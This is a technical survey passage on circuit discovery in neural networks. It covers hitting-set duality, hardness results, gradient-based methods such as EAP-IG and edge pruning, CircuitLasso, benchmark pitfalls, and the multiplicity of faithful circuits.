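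In networks with shortcuts around their components, adding a component to a passing circuit can make it fail, even when the activations are closed under mixing. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, one component adds $-x$ to it, and a second outputs whatever positive amount remains. In the full model nothing remains, so the second component always outputs 0, and a circuit with neither component passes. If we add the second component to the circuit and patch the first with its value from a smaller input, the second component outputs a positive number, which is wrong. The published proof has a gap here because it relies on the assumption that components in the circuit keep their full-model activations. In a network without shortcuts, closure under mixing is enough to prevent this failure.

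A stricter test would solve both problems by allowing each omitted component to take any value in a fixed range, in any combination with the others. The range would have to include every value the component could compute under such replacements. The test is monotone by the argument above. But a circuit would then have to withstand combinations of values that the model never produces, so it may need many more components.

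### Circuits as hitting sets

With a monotone test, there is an exact relationship between circuits and blocking sets, the sets of components whose removal from the full model makes the test fail:

$$C \text{ passes} \iff C \text{ contains a member of every blocking set}$$

Suppose $C$ passes but contains no member of some blocking set $B$. Removing $B$ from the full model leaves a circuit that contains all of $C$, so by monotonicity that circuit passes. This contradicts the assumption that $B$ is a blocking set. Conversely, suppose $C$ fails. Removing everything outside $C$ leaves only $C$, which fails, so the components outside $C$ form a blocking set, and $C$ contains none of them.

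The faithful circuits are therefore the hitting sets of the blocking sets, and the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set. Conversely, the smallest blocking set is the smallest hitting set of the faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues call this a duality.

We only need the minimal blocking sets, which stop blocking if any member is dropped. In the clique network, the input neuron, the output neuron, Ana, Ben and Cal each form a blocking set alone. Without the output neuron the network cannot output 1, and removing any of the other four leaves fewer than three acquaintance neurons active. Removing only Dee's neuron, or only one acquaintance neuron, still leaves three active. Any two of these five remaining neurons form a minimal blocking set, except Dee's neuron and the one for Cal and Dee's acquaintance, so there are nine minimal blocking pairs.

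Every circuit must contain the five indispensable neurons and at least one neuron from each of the nine pairs. The three acquaintance neurons for Ana, Ben and Cal cover all nine pairs, and no two neurons do. Adding these three to the five indispensable neurons gives the same eight-neuron circuit as before.

The duality can fail badly when the test is not monotone. In the six-component XOR network, each of $v_1$ to $v_5$ is a blocking set on its own, so the smallest hitting set has five members, while the smallest circuit has one.

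### How many backups can a search handle?

The duality suggests a measure of how hard a particular network is. The following results are inferences from it, not results in Hadad and colleagues' paper. Suppose the test is monotone and no minimal blocking set has more than $m$ members. We can then find every minimal blocking set by removing each group of up to $m$ components, which takes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \binom{n}{i}$$

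tests, or about $n^m$ for a fixed $m$. If a function has one main component and two backups, each able to do the whole job, then $m$ is at least 3.

With $m = 1$, every component that matters shows an effect when removed alone. The smallest circuit consists of exactly those components, and $n$ tests identify it. There are no other subset-minimal circuits, so greedy deletion finds it regardless of the order in which it tries components. Circuit researchers implicitly assume $m = 1$ when they discard every component whose removal has no effect.

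With $m = 2$, the circuit must include every component that is indispensable on its own and at least one member of each remaining pair. If we treat these pairs as edges and their members as vertices, choosing the members is the vertex cover problem.

This is still NP-hard, because any street map can arise in this way. Given a map, we can build a network with an always-on component for each junction and a component for each street that is on if at least one of the street's two junction components is on. The output is on only if every street component is on. Every faithful circuit must then keep all the street components and enough junction components to cover every street.

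The approximation method for vertex cover still works. It starts with all the indispensable components, then repeatedly adds both members of an uncovered pair until every pair is covered. The resulting circuit is at most twice the minimum size. For larger $m$, each step adds every member of an uncovered blocking set, and the circuit is at most $m$ times the minimum size.

Finding the blocking sets is likely to take most of the time. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the numbers of tests are:

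| Group size | Groups of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |

At ten tests per second, all the triples would take about 13.5 hours to test and all the groups of four about 20 days. The 32,000 edges in the finer graph already form 512 million pairs.

These bounds are consistent with the hardness results for small circuits, because $m$ can be large in clique networks. If a network has 100 acquaintance neurons and its output needs only three of them, someone removing only acquaintance neurons must remove 98 to be sure of breaking the output. Backup heads in language models show that $m$ is often more than 1, but nobody has measured how large it gets for a realistic faithfulness test.

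Researchers don't have to know $m$ in advance. Hadad and colleagues' algorithm finds all blocking sets with one member, then two, then three, and computes a smallest hitting set after each round. If the faithfulness test is monotone, the smallest circuit must hit all the blocking sets found so far, so it cannot be smaller than this hitting set. If the hitting set passes the test, it is a smallest circuit and the search can stop.

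### Using SAT solvers

A SAT solver can also search for a local circuit directly, since checking a circuit on one input is easy. For the clique network, let $k_i$ be true if neuron $i$ is in the circuit and $a_i$ be true if it is active. The condition for Ana and Ben's acquaintance neuron is

$$a_{AB} \leftrightarrow k_{AB} \wedge a_A \wedge a_B$$

The formula contains a similar condition for every other neuron. It also requires that at least three acquaintance neurons be active, that the output neuron be in the circuit, and that at most eight of the $k_i$ be true. Any satisfying assignment describes a faithful circuit with at most eight neurons. If the solver proves that no satisfying assignment exists, every faithful circuit has more than eight neurons.

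Encoding a language model this way would be much harder. The formula would have to represent finite-precision arithmetic, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. Each multiplication takes many logical conditions, so the formula would need billions in total.

The hitting-set approach uses the network only to run the faithfulness tests and leaves it out of the formula. The formula has one yes-or-no variable for each component and one condition for each blocking set. For example, a blocking set of heads 3, 7 and 12 becomes the condition "3 or 7 or 12 is in the circuit". A MaxSAT solver then finds the smallest set of components that satisfies every condition. Hadad and colleagues used the MaxSAT solver RC2 for this step.

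One could also derive the conditions from failed candidates instead of testing every small group. If a proposed circuit fails, everything outside it is a blocking set. One can shrink this set to a minimal one with at most $n$ further tests, add the corresponding condition, and run the solver again to get a new candidate. Integer programming handles cycles in causal graphs similarly, adding a rule only when a proposed answer violates it. The number of rounds can still grow exponentially, but each round gives a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

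This method also needs a monotone test, so that one failure rules out every smaller circuit inside the failed candidate. Otherwise, a failure rules out only the candidate itself, and the solver may have to try almost every subset.

### What verification adds and costs

In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of greedy deletion on small vision models. One version tested circuits on a few sampled inputs. The other used a verifier to check every input in a small region around those samples. For each input, the circuit's score for the correct class, or its prediction in the TaxiNet regression task, had to stay within a fixed tolerance of the model's. Both versions replaced omitted components with zero.

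| Model | Components | Average size, sampled test | Average size, verified test | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
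| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits were robust because the search accepted a deletion only after verifying that the circuit remained robust. On average, they needed only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits. On a test that required a digit circuit to preserve only half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, however, verified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons and sampled ones 5.2.

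The regions were also very small. In the main experiment on the digit model, each pixel's value could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the verified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A guarantee over a larger region can therefore require most of the network, even though the same model has much smaller circuits for individual inputs.

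A similar experiment varied the replacement values instead of the inputs. The verified circuits had to stay faithful for every set of replacement values from a small region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. In the digit model, the verified circuits were smaller than the others, with 17.0 neurons compared with about 20. This is plausible because replacing an activation with a nearby value can disturb the network less than replacing it with zero.

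Hadad and colleagues studied minimality by running the hitting-set algorithm on 50 digit images, with a test that varied both inputs and replacement values. The 34 neurons form 6,579 groups of one to three neurons, and checking them took thousands of verifier calls per image. These tests are independent, so 14 processes could run them in parallel, whereas greedy deletion must run its tests in sequence because each result determines the next test.

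For some images, the greedy circuit matched the lower bound from the hitting set, so it was a smallest circuit if the test was monotone. For some images, the hitting set also passed the test. Binary search was fastest but returned larger circuits. The region for replacement values was slightly larger than the region for inputs, as the monotonicity condition requires, but this alone does not make the activations closed under mixing. No circuit was smaller than its supposed lower bound, which is encouraging but does not prove that the test was monotone.

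Verification takes up most of the running time in these experiments, rather than the greedy search. Verifying even one property of a network with piecewise-linear activations is NP-hard, and current verifiers still don't work well on transformers. Researchers can run the same searches on language models with ordinary sampled tests, each of which requires one batch of model runs. Any guarantee of minimality would then apply only to the sampled inputs and the chosen replacement values, and the hitting-set bounds would still require a monotone test.

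## Do gradient and regression methods solve the problem or replace it?

Another way to search is to let each edge be partly in the graph and use calculus to adjust all the edges at once. This can make searches over millions of possible edges feasible, but the methods either find only a local optimum of the original problem or solve an easier one. Researchers in causal structure learning tried this first, and their experience also gives reason to be cautious about benchmarks.

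### Turning "no cycles" into an equation

In score-based causal search, the main obstacle is that the graph must not contain a cycle. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, expressed this requirement as a smooth equation. Their method, NOTEARS, represents a graph on $d$ variables as a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from variable $i$ to variable $j$ and zero means there is no edge. Given $n$ records in a data matrix $X$, the method minimizes

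$$\frac{1}{2n}\|X - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting each variable from its parents. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which favours graphs with few edges. $W \circ W$ is $W$ with every entry squared.

The function $h$ measures how far the graph is from having no cycles. If a matrix has a 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere, the diagonal of its $k$th power gives the number of $k$-step routes from each node back to itself. A DAG has no such routes. The matrix exponential adds up all the powers, dividing the $k$th by $k!$, and the trace sums the diagonal. The zeroth power contributes $d$, which the formula subtracts. Squaring the weights makes them non-negative, so the contributions of different cycles cannot cancel.

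For two variables with an edge of weight $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$. With $a = 1$, $h$ is about 1.09 when $b = 1$, about 0.01 when $b = 0.1$, and 0 when $b = 0$. An optimizer can therefore weaken one edge of a cycle gradually instead of choosing at once which edge to delete.

The problem is still NP-hard, because the equation describes exactly the same set of graphs. In the two-variable example, the permitted matrices are those with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies halfway between the permitted points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but it has a cycle. The set is therefore not convex, and an optimizer can get stuck at a stationary point, where no small change helps although a better graph exists. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that their method finds a stationary point, but they report that the score of that point was close to the true optimum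 on problems that an exact solver could handle.

### How variances revealed the causal order

NOTEARS outperformed earlier methods on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the way researchers generated the data could explain why NOTEARS and similar methods performed so well.

Suppose $A$ has variance 1 and $B$ is $A$ plus independent noise of variance 1, so $B$ has variance 2. If a learner treats $A$ as the cause, the unexplained variance is 1 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, or 2 in total. If it treats $B$ as the cause, the unexplained variance is 2 for $B$ and 0.5 for $A$, or 2.5 in total. Minimizing squared error therefore gives the correct direction in this example.

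However, this success depends on the units. If $A$ is a length and we record it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The totals are then 101 for the correct direction and 52 for the wrong one. If we rescale both variables to variance 1, the totals are equal. With two variables, least squares always treats the one with the smaller variance as the cause.

Simulated data usually favour this rule. Researchers often draw edge weights with magnitudes between 0.5 and 2 and give every variable noise of similar size. In a chain of five variables with weights of 1.25 and noise of variance 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2.6, 5.0, 8.8 and 14.8 in causal order. Reisach and colleagues use the term varsortability for the agreement between the order of the variances and the causal order.

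To test how much the variables' variances mattered, the researchers used a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then predicts each one from those before it. The predictions use Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero by penalizing their absolute size. The baseline matched the continuous methods on common simulated data. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the continuous methods no longer recovered the true graph or its equivalence class.

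Rescaling does not remove every clue to the causal order. In the five-variable chain, noise accounts for 39% of the second variable's variance but only 7% of the fifth's, and rescaling does not change these shares. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes how later variables in large simulated systems become almost deterministic. A simple baseline can again do well, this time by using how predictable each variable is from the others.

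NOTEARS had not failed at its optimization problem, but it scored well on the benchmark because the loss function and the data generator happened to favour the same order. Poor benchmarks also make it hard to choose a method for real data. *Cross-Validating Causal Discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* attributes the lack of widely celebrated practical breakthroughs partly to this difficulty, since most extensive evaluations use simulated data.

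### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

In circuit discovery, the causal order of the components is known, and the computation needed to test edges is the more immediate problem. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges separately takes at least 32,000 runs per example. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a few runs.

Let $L$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the gap between the right and wrong names. Let $a$ be an activation on the original input and $a'$ its value on the corrupted input. For a small change, calculus gives

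$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a L$$

where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes with the activation. The estimated effect of patching is therefore $(a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a L$. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all activations, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for an edge, multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

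The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the original and corrupted activations. Suppose a component outputs $\min(x, 1)$, and a head supplies $x = 3$ on the original input and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching the head lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $x = 3$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two inputs:

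$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_a L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the numerical representations of the original and corrupted text, and the gradient is computed with the network running on the mixture of the two. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that EAP can be seen as the case $m = 1$. If the head's output changes in proportion to the mixture, five points give an estimate of −0.6 in this example, and the estimate approaches the correct value of −1 as $m$ grows.

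Even a good score for each edge does not determine which edges to keep. In the toy AND and OR gates with two heads, moving both heads together from their corrupted to their normal values gives each head an average gradient of 0.5 in either gate. Integrated gradients therefore assigns every head an effect of −0.5. Yet the smallest circuit needs both heads of the AND gate and only one head of the OR gate. This example is inferred from the formula, but Wu and Barez point out more generally that the effect of corrupting two edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

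Attribution patching therefore solves the problem of ranking edges. Researchers then turn the ranking into a circuit, for example by keeping the highest-scoring edges. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) cites the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues and explicitly replaces the usual circuit, which either includes or excludes each edge, with a "soft circuit", which scores each edge by the effect of ablating it alone.

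This can be enough to compare behaviours. Sun used soft circuits to compare 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, without needing to find a smallest circuit. The problems varied in the number of digits in each operand. Those with a longer first number had different soft circuits from those with a longer second number, and swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

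The ranking can be a serious limitation when explaining a single answer. Wu and Barez applied EAP-IG to individual astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuits needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges before they did better than randomly chosen circuits, and more integration steps did not help.

However, the earlier circuits were large because EAP-IG had failed to find much smaller ones. Wu and Barez generated paraphrases of each question, used them to propose several circuits, and kept the one that worked best on the original question. Across MMLU questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average.

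### Adjusting all the edges together

Edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluates edges jointly. It gives each edge a gate $g_e$ between 0 and 1, and the later component receives a mixture of the edge's original and corrupted values:

$$g_e a_e + (1 - g_e) a'_e$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the gates to keep the output close to the full model's while making the gates as small as possible overall. The edges whose gates stay high become the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

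This is closer to the original problem than ranking edges separately, since the objective measures what the whole circuit does. But training can leave a gate partly open, while a real circuit must either keep or remove each edge. If both gates in the toy OR example are 0.5, the receiving component gets a total input of 1 and gives the correct output. The total gate value is also 1, the same as for keeping one head. Rounding both gates down breaks the circuit, and rounding both up keeps an unnecessary head. Some methods discourage partly open gates by switching edges fully on or off at random during training.

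For a fixed error limit, the total gate value at the true optimum of the gated problem is a lower bound on the number of edges in any circuit that meets the limit. Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, so it doesn't guarantee such a bound. It approximately solves a relaxed version of the problem, and the circuit still has to be tested after the gates are rounded.

### Making one prompt's computation linear

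Anthropic's attribution graph method, published in 2025, replaces part of the model itself. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of a model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head reads from each position. They also freeze the normalization factors and add corrections for the transcoder's errors.

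With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier active features, the corrections and the prompt's tokens, plus a constant. The contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. Finding the ten largest contributors to a feature then only requires sorting them. As with Chow and Liu's trees, the problem is easy because the total is a sum over edges.

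An attribution graph breaks down a replacement model's computation on a single prompt. It does not explain why a head attended to a particular position, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Removing features from the original model could change those patterns, so the largest contributors in the graph may not form a faithful circuit in the original model. Wu and Barez also object that transcoders take a lot of compute to train and often fail to reproduce the original activations, although they consider attribution graphs complementary to their own method.

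### Predicting activations from earlier activations

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) borrows directly from causal structure learning. Its method, CircuitLasso, starts with the same kind of objective as NOTEARS. The order of the network's layers is known, so the method needs no constraint to rule out cycles, and only Lasso regression remains. The regression is convex, so a solver can get as close to the optimum as required.

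CircuitLasso records activations on the original and corrupted prompts and averages them over the tokens of each prompt. It then regresses each component's activation on those of earlier components and proposes an edge wherever a coefficient is nonzero. It uses no backward passes or patching.

This is consistent with Koivisto's result that choosing parents is hard even when the order is known, which concerns objectives that penalize the number of parents or the size of a probability table. Lasso instead penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients, and the parents it selects can differ from the best small set.

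CircuitLasso also changes what the circuit has to do. It predicts each component's activation separately, whether or not that activation affects the output. The regression finds a sparse map of which activations predict which others, and researchers can trace this map back from the output to find the parts relevant to a behaviour.

Recorded activations alone can leave it ambiguous which neuron another neuron reads. Suppose one neuron always copies an earlier neuron, and a third neuron reads only the copy. The first two have identical activations on every prompt, so either predicts the third perfectly. Lasso's objective has the same value whether the copy gets a coefficient of 1, the original does, or the two split it. Patching the copy while leaving the original unchanged would show that the third neuron reads the copy. CircuitLasso saves time by not running such interventions.

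Yin and colleagues compared the methods on the 16 main synthetic tasks and the indirect-object task from InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. An error is either a missing edge or an edge that is not in the true circuit.

| Method | Average errors per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
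| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | About 60 s |

The linear version was about three times as fast as EAP-IG but made slightly more errors. The speedup depends on the setting, because the computation the regression needs grows with the square of the number of network locations it includes. Yin and colleagues prove that the linear version is faster only under certain conditions on prompt length.

They also applied the method to sparse autoencoder features, which have too many possible edges between them to patch each one. One layer of GPT-2 small had 32,768 features, so there are about 1.1 billion possible edges between two layers. Some of the resulting paths were plausible, such as a feature for words ending in "-self" that persisted through several layers. Others were spurious, such as a link between this feature and one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two occur together in sentences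 such as "He said that himself was hungry."

In another test, they trained classifiers to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They used Lasso to rank the features of one layer, manually identified those related to gender, and removed them. In Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds of computation, compared with 908 for an intervention-based method. The retrained classifiers were 96.9% accurate on balanced data with Lasso and 96.0% with the intervention-based method. The experiment shows that the features are useful, but it does not test a circuit across several layers.

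Yin and colleagues do not claim that the data determine the true graph (identifiability). Identifiability theorems require conditions such as independent noise, but activations are deterministic, and the regression's noise term is only the error of its linear approximation. They also caution against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects and leave a comparison with edge pruning for future work. They object that edge pruning needs a parameter for every candidate edge. Their regression does too, although fitting it does not require backward passes through the language model.

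### Which methods work best?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit methods on real language models. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole network. They scored a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. The circuit–model distance is the area between $f$ and 1 across the different sizes, so lower is better. The published baseline results include:

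| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, simple multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
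| Learned gates | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |

EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best on average across the tasks, but no method was best in every case. Learned gates were competitive where the researchers could run them, but they needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

Exact patching sometimes did much worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also note that knowing each edge's exact individual effect may not reveal what happens when many edges are removed together. Better estimates of single-edge effects therefore do not necessarily lead to better circuits.

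The circuits can also vary considerably from one dataset to another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that the standard deviation of exact edge effects across inputs was often about half the mean on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. If the circuits are the same size, about 72% of the edges in one also appear in the other. The overlap rose to about 80% of the combined edges when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

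An edge may matter for only some prompts, so variation in its effect across inputs is not necessarily an error. Averaging over more prompts also reduces sampling error. But turning scores into a circuit requires a cutoff, and a small change in an edge's average score can add the edge to the circuit or remove it.

The choice of settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of predicting a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit that had little in common with the most typical circuit: the two shared only 8.6% of their combined edges. However, some of the circuits compared do not work well. On the indirect-object task, they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on about 70% or more of the inputs, so their instability is only weak evidence of how much faithful circuits vary.

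### Can a model learn how to search?

The methods so far start again for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the search. At each step, the network can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It receives a reward for removing edges and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

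Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours of GPT-2 small and then tried it on seven others, with mixed results. On a simple logic task, for example, it returned 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83, where 1 means a perfect match. After a little more training on that task, it returned 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.92. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long usually kept larger circuits, which suggests that some of the learned pruning had transferred.

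The next table compares the policy with ACDC (the greedy deletion method of Conmy and colleagues) and with a greedy search that uses EAP-IG scores. Each method looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For EAP-IG, the table gives the better result from two ways of scoring the edges. The policy had received further training on the last three behaviours.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
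|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 edges | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 edges | 100 edges | 390 edges |
| Simple logic | 108 edges | Not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges |
| Capital of a country | Not reached, best 0.72 | 3,000 edges | Not reached, 650 edges at 0.89 |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. It used about 3,400 to 20,000 forward passes per behaviour. The policy used about 2,500, but its original training took about 600,000 and its further training about 40,000 per behaviour, so it saved no forward passes overall in these experiments.

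The policy also depends on EAP-IG, which first reduces the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. Khadka excluded one well-known behaviour, continuing a repeated sequence, because finding a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges.

One result does support searching over combinations of edges. A circuit of the same size built from the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores would have left out 30% to 50% of the edges that the policy kept. Removing these edges reduced faithfulness for nine of ten behaviours. The policy had learned to keep some useful edges that EAP-IG ranked too low, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

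### Could circuit benchmarks have a similar flaw?

Yin and colleagues argue that varsortability is not a problem for CircuitLasso because the network supplies the causal order. They are right, but a circuit benchmark could reward other shortcuts. The published results already give some reasons for concern, although most of the analysis below is inferred from them.

The 16 synthetic tasks in the InterpBench comparison have only 53 true edges in total, or 3.3 per task, so a method that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.3 errors. EAP averaged 3.1, CircuitLasso 2.3 and EAP-IG 2.2. The empty circuit would make fewer errors than CircuitLasso on three of the tasks. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG have similar error counts, but on average they found only 40% and 49% of a task's true edges, respectively.

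A method that measures no causal effects can also score well against a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues tested information flow routes, which keeps an edge when one component's output is similar to the next component's input. They measured how well each method's scores separated true edges from false ones in a network trained to have a known indirect-object circuit. Information flow routes and EAP-IG with mixed inputs both scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect, while random scores got 0.44. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, the circuit–model distance was 0.62 for information flow routes and 0.03 for EAP-IG. Similarity may therefore reveal the circuit in the specially trained network but not in an ordinary one.

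Tests on ordinary models avoid this problem, but they can give too much weight to large circuits. The circuit–model distance gives about 60% of its weight to circuits with 20% or 50% of the edges, and 1.4% to those with 1% or less. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would score 0.014, about as well as the best methods in the table. Yet the 211-edge circuit that ACDC found for the indirect-object task contains only about 0.7% of GPT-2 small's edges. Anyone looking for small circuits would learn more from comparing methods at a few small sizes.

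The change of units that exposed the problem with NOTEARS has a counterpart in circuits. In a network whose neurons output zero when their total input is negative, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network still computes the same function, and the effects of patching stay the same. So do attribution scores, because the activation difference grows tenfold and the gradient shrinks tenfold. With Lasso, however, making a neuron's activations ten times larger effectively makes the penalty one-tenth as strong when the method chooses that neuron's parents, so the neuron can end up with more of them. Rescaling the predictors, as Yin and colleagues do, does not prevent this. Running a method before and after such a change would be an easy way to test whether its circuits depend on arbitrary scales.

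## What if many circuits explain the behaviour equally well?

Circuit searches often return different circuits for the same behaviour. Some of this variation is search error, but some could arise because the network contains several adequate circuits. Researchers in causal structure learning responded to a similar ambiguity by changing what their algorithms return.

### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

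Three different graphs imply that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$, and imply no other independence:

$$X \to Y \to Z, \qquad X \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z, \qquad X \leftarrow Y \to Z$$

Independence tests on observational data cannot distinguish them, no matter how many records there are, but the tests can rule out the collider $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$.

Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) cites Verma and Pearl's proof that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between unconnected variables. With 20 variables, checking these two conditions avoids comparing about 50 million possible independence statements.

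A learner can therefore report the whole class as one essential graph. *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019) describes how to build this graph from any member of the class, using the same two steps that PC uses to orient edges. For the three graphs above, the result is $X - Y - Z$, with both edges undirected. If we add a variable for whether someone's parents smoke to the four-variable smoking example, and connect it only to Smoker, the new edge stays undirected and the others keep their arrows.

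This changed the computational task mainly because one small graph can represent a huge class of DAGs. If ten variables are all connected to one another, a single undirected graph stands for 3,628,800 DAGs. The search shrinks less, since the 3.8 million DAGs on six variables still form about 1.1 million classes.

Algorithms also had to move between classes, as GES does. *On the Construction of the Inclusion Boundary Neighbourhood for Markov Equivalence Classes* (2013) works out which classes are one step away from the current one, and *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (2012) uses a random walk over classes. Finding the smallest Bayesian network is still NP-hard when searching over classes, because equivalent DAGs need equally many parameters. Claassen and colleagues avoided that problem by changing the target again, to graphs with bidirected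 edges.

### How many faithful circuits can a network have?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the correct output perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, even with the densest circuits excluded. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

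These counts include circuits of different sizes, so some may be smaller circuits with a useless component added. XOR also has only four inputs apart from noise, which makes it easy for a circuit to pass. But Méloux and colleagues report that keeping only the sparsest circuits would still have left more than one explanation.

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for one that differs from those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this by learning an on-off gate for each edge. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges,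 or 4.1% of their combined edges.

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice that expected by chance. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds had an overlap of 18.5%. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps of 5% to 11%. The two indirect-object circuits had a component overlap of 64%, but each used about 70% of all components, so random choices would already overlap by about 54%.

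Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such pairs exist. It makes four assumptions:

- Each edge adds a separate term to the residual stream, and normalization plays no role.
- The edges' effects on the output approximately add up.
- The model's preferred answer leads by more than twice the largest change that pruning makes to any score.
- Two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution on every prompt.

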